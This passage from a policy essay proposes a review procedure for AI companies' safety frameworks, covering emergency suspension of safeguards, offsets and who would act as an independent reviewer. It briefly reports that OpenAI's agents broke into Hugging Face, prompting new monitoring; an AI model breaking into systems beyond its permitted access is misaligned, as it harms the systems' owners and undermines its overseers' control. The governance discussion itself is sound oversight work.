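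In the opening example, the quarterly reports would fail at this stage, so the developer could drop its filter only by using one of the other two defences.

### Emergencies

The procedure never delays an improvement, even though its evaluation takes a month. This matters because AI companies sometimes have to act within hours, and critics could reasonably complain that a month is too slow. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company introduced monitoring that, according to Constantin, adds about 20% in computing overhead. Under this procedure, OpenAI could have introduced the monitoring immediately and would need a review only if it promised to keep it and later wanted to stop.

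A developer may occasionally need to loosen a safeguard quickly. During an epidemic, for instance, a filter might block doctors who urgently need information about a virus. The developer could suspend that part of the filter at once, publish a notice, and restore it after 14 days unless a reviewer had approved a longer suspension. Nuclear operators have a similar exception under 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets them depart from their licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public.

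The exception should not cover a rival's product launch. That may be urgent for the business, but the public is rarely in danger because a company waits another month. Revisions also tend to take much longer than a month. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took about a year to get through the company, so 30 days of outside review would have added less than a tenth to that time. Developers would notice the delay more with small revisions, but those should take much less time to review.

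### Who would run it

The lack of an independent reviewer is a more serious problem. Stelling and colleagues found that the median framework scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies therefore don't describe an internal check on their managers, let alone an outside body that could refuse a revision.

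The first stage can start without one, because anyone can compare two published documents, as Zhu did. The EU's AI Office could also make this comparison, since it already receives updates from companies that sign the Code of Practice.

The second stage is harder. METR could assess the evidence for an offset, but it has no power to reject one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the board committee at OpenAI come closer to having that power, but each is part of the organisation it would judge. A developer could pay for an outside review without controlling it if someone else chose the reviewer and the reviewer could publish without permission. The quality of these reviews would probably vary at first.

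The simplest answer is to give offsets no credit until an independent reviewer can accept or refuse them. Developers could still revise their frameworks, but they would have to publicly disclose every weakening as such and could not claim that an improvement elsewhere had cancelled it. Developers that wanted credit for offsets would then have a reason to help set up such a reviewer.
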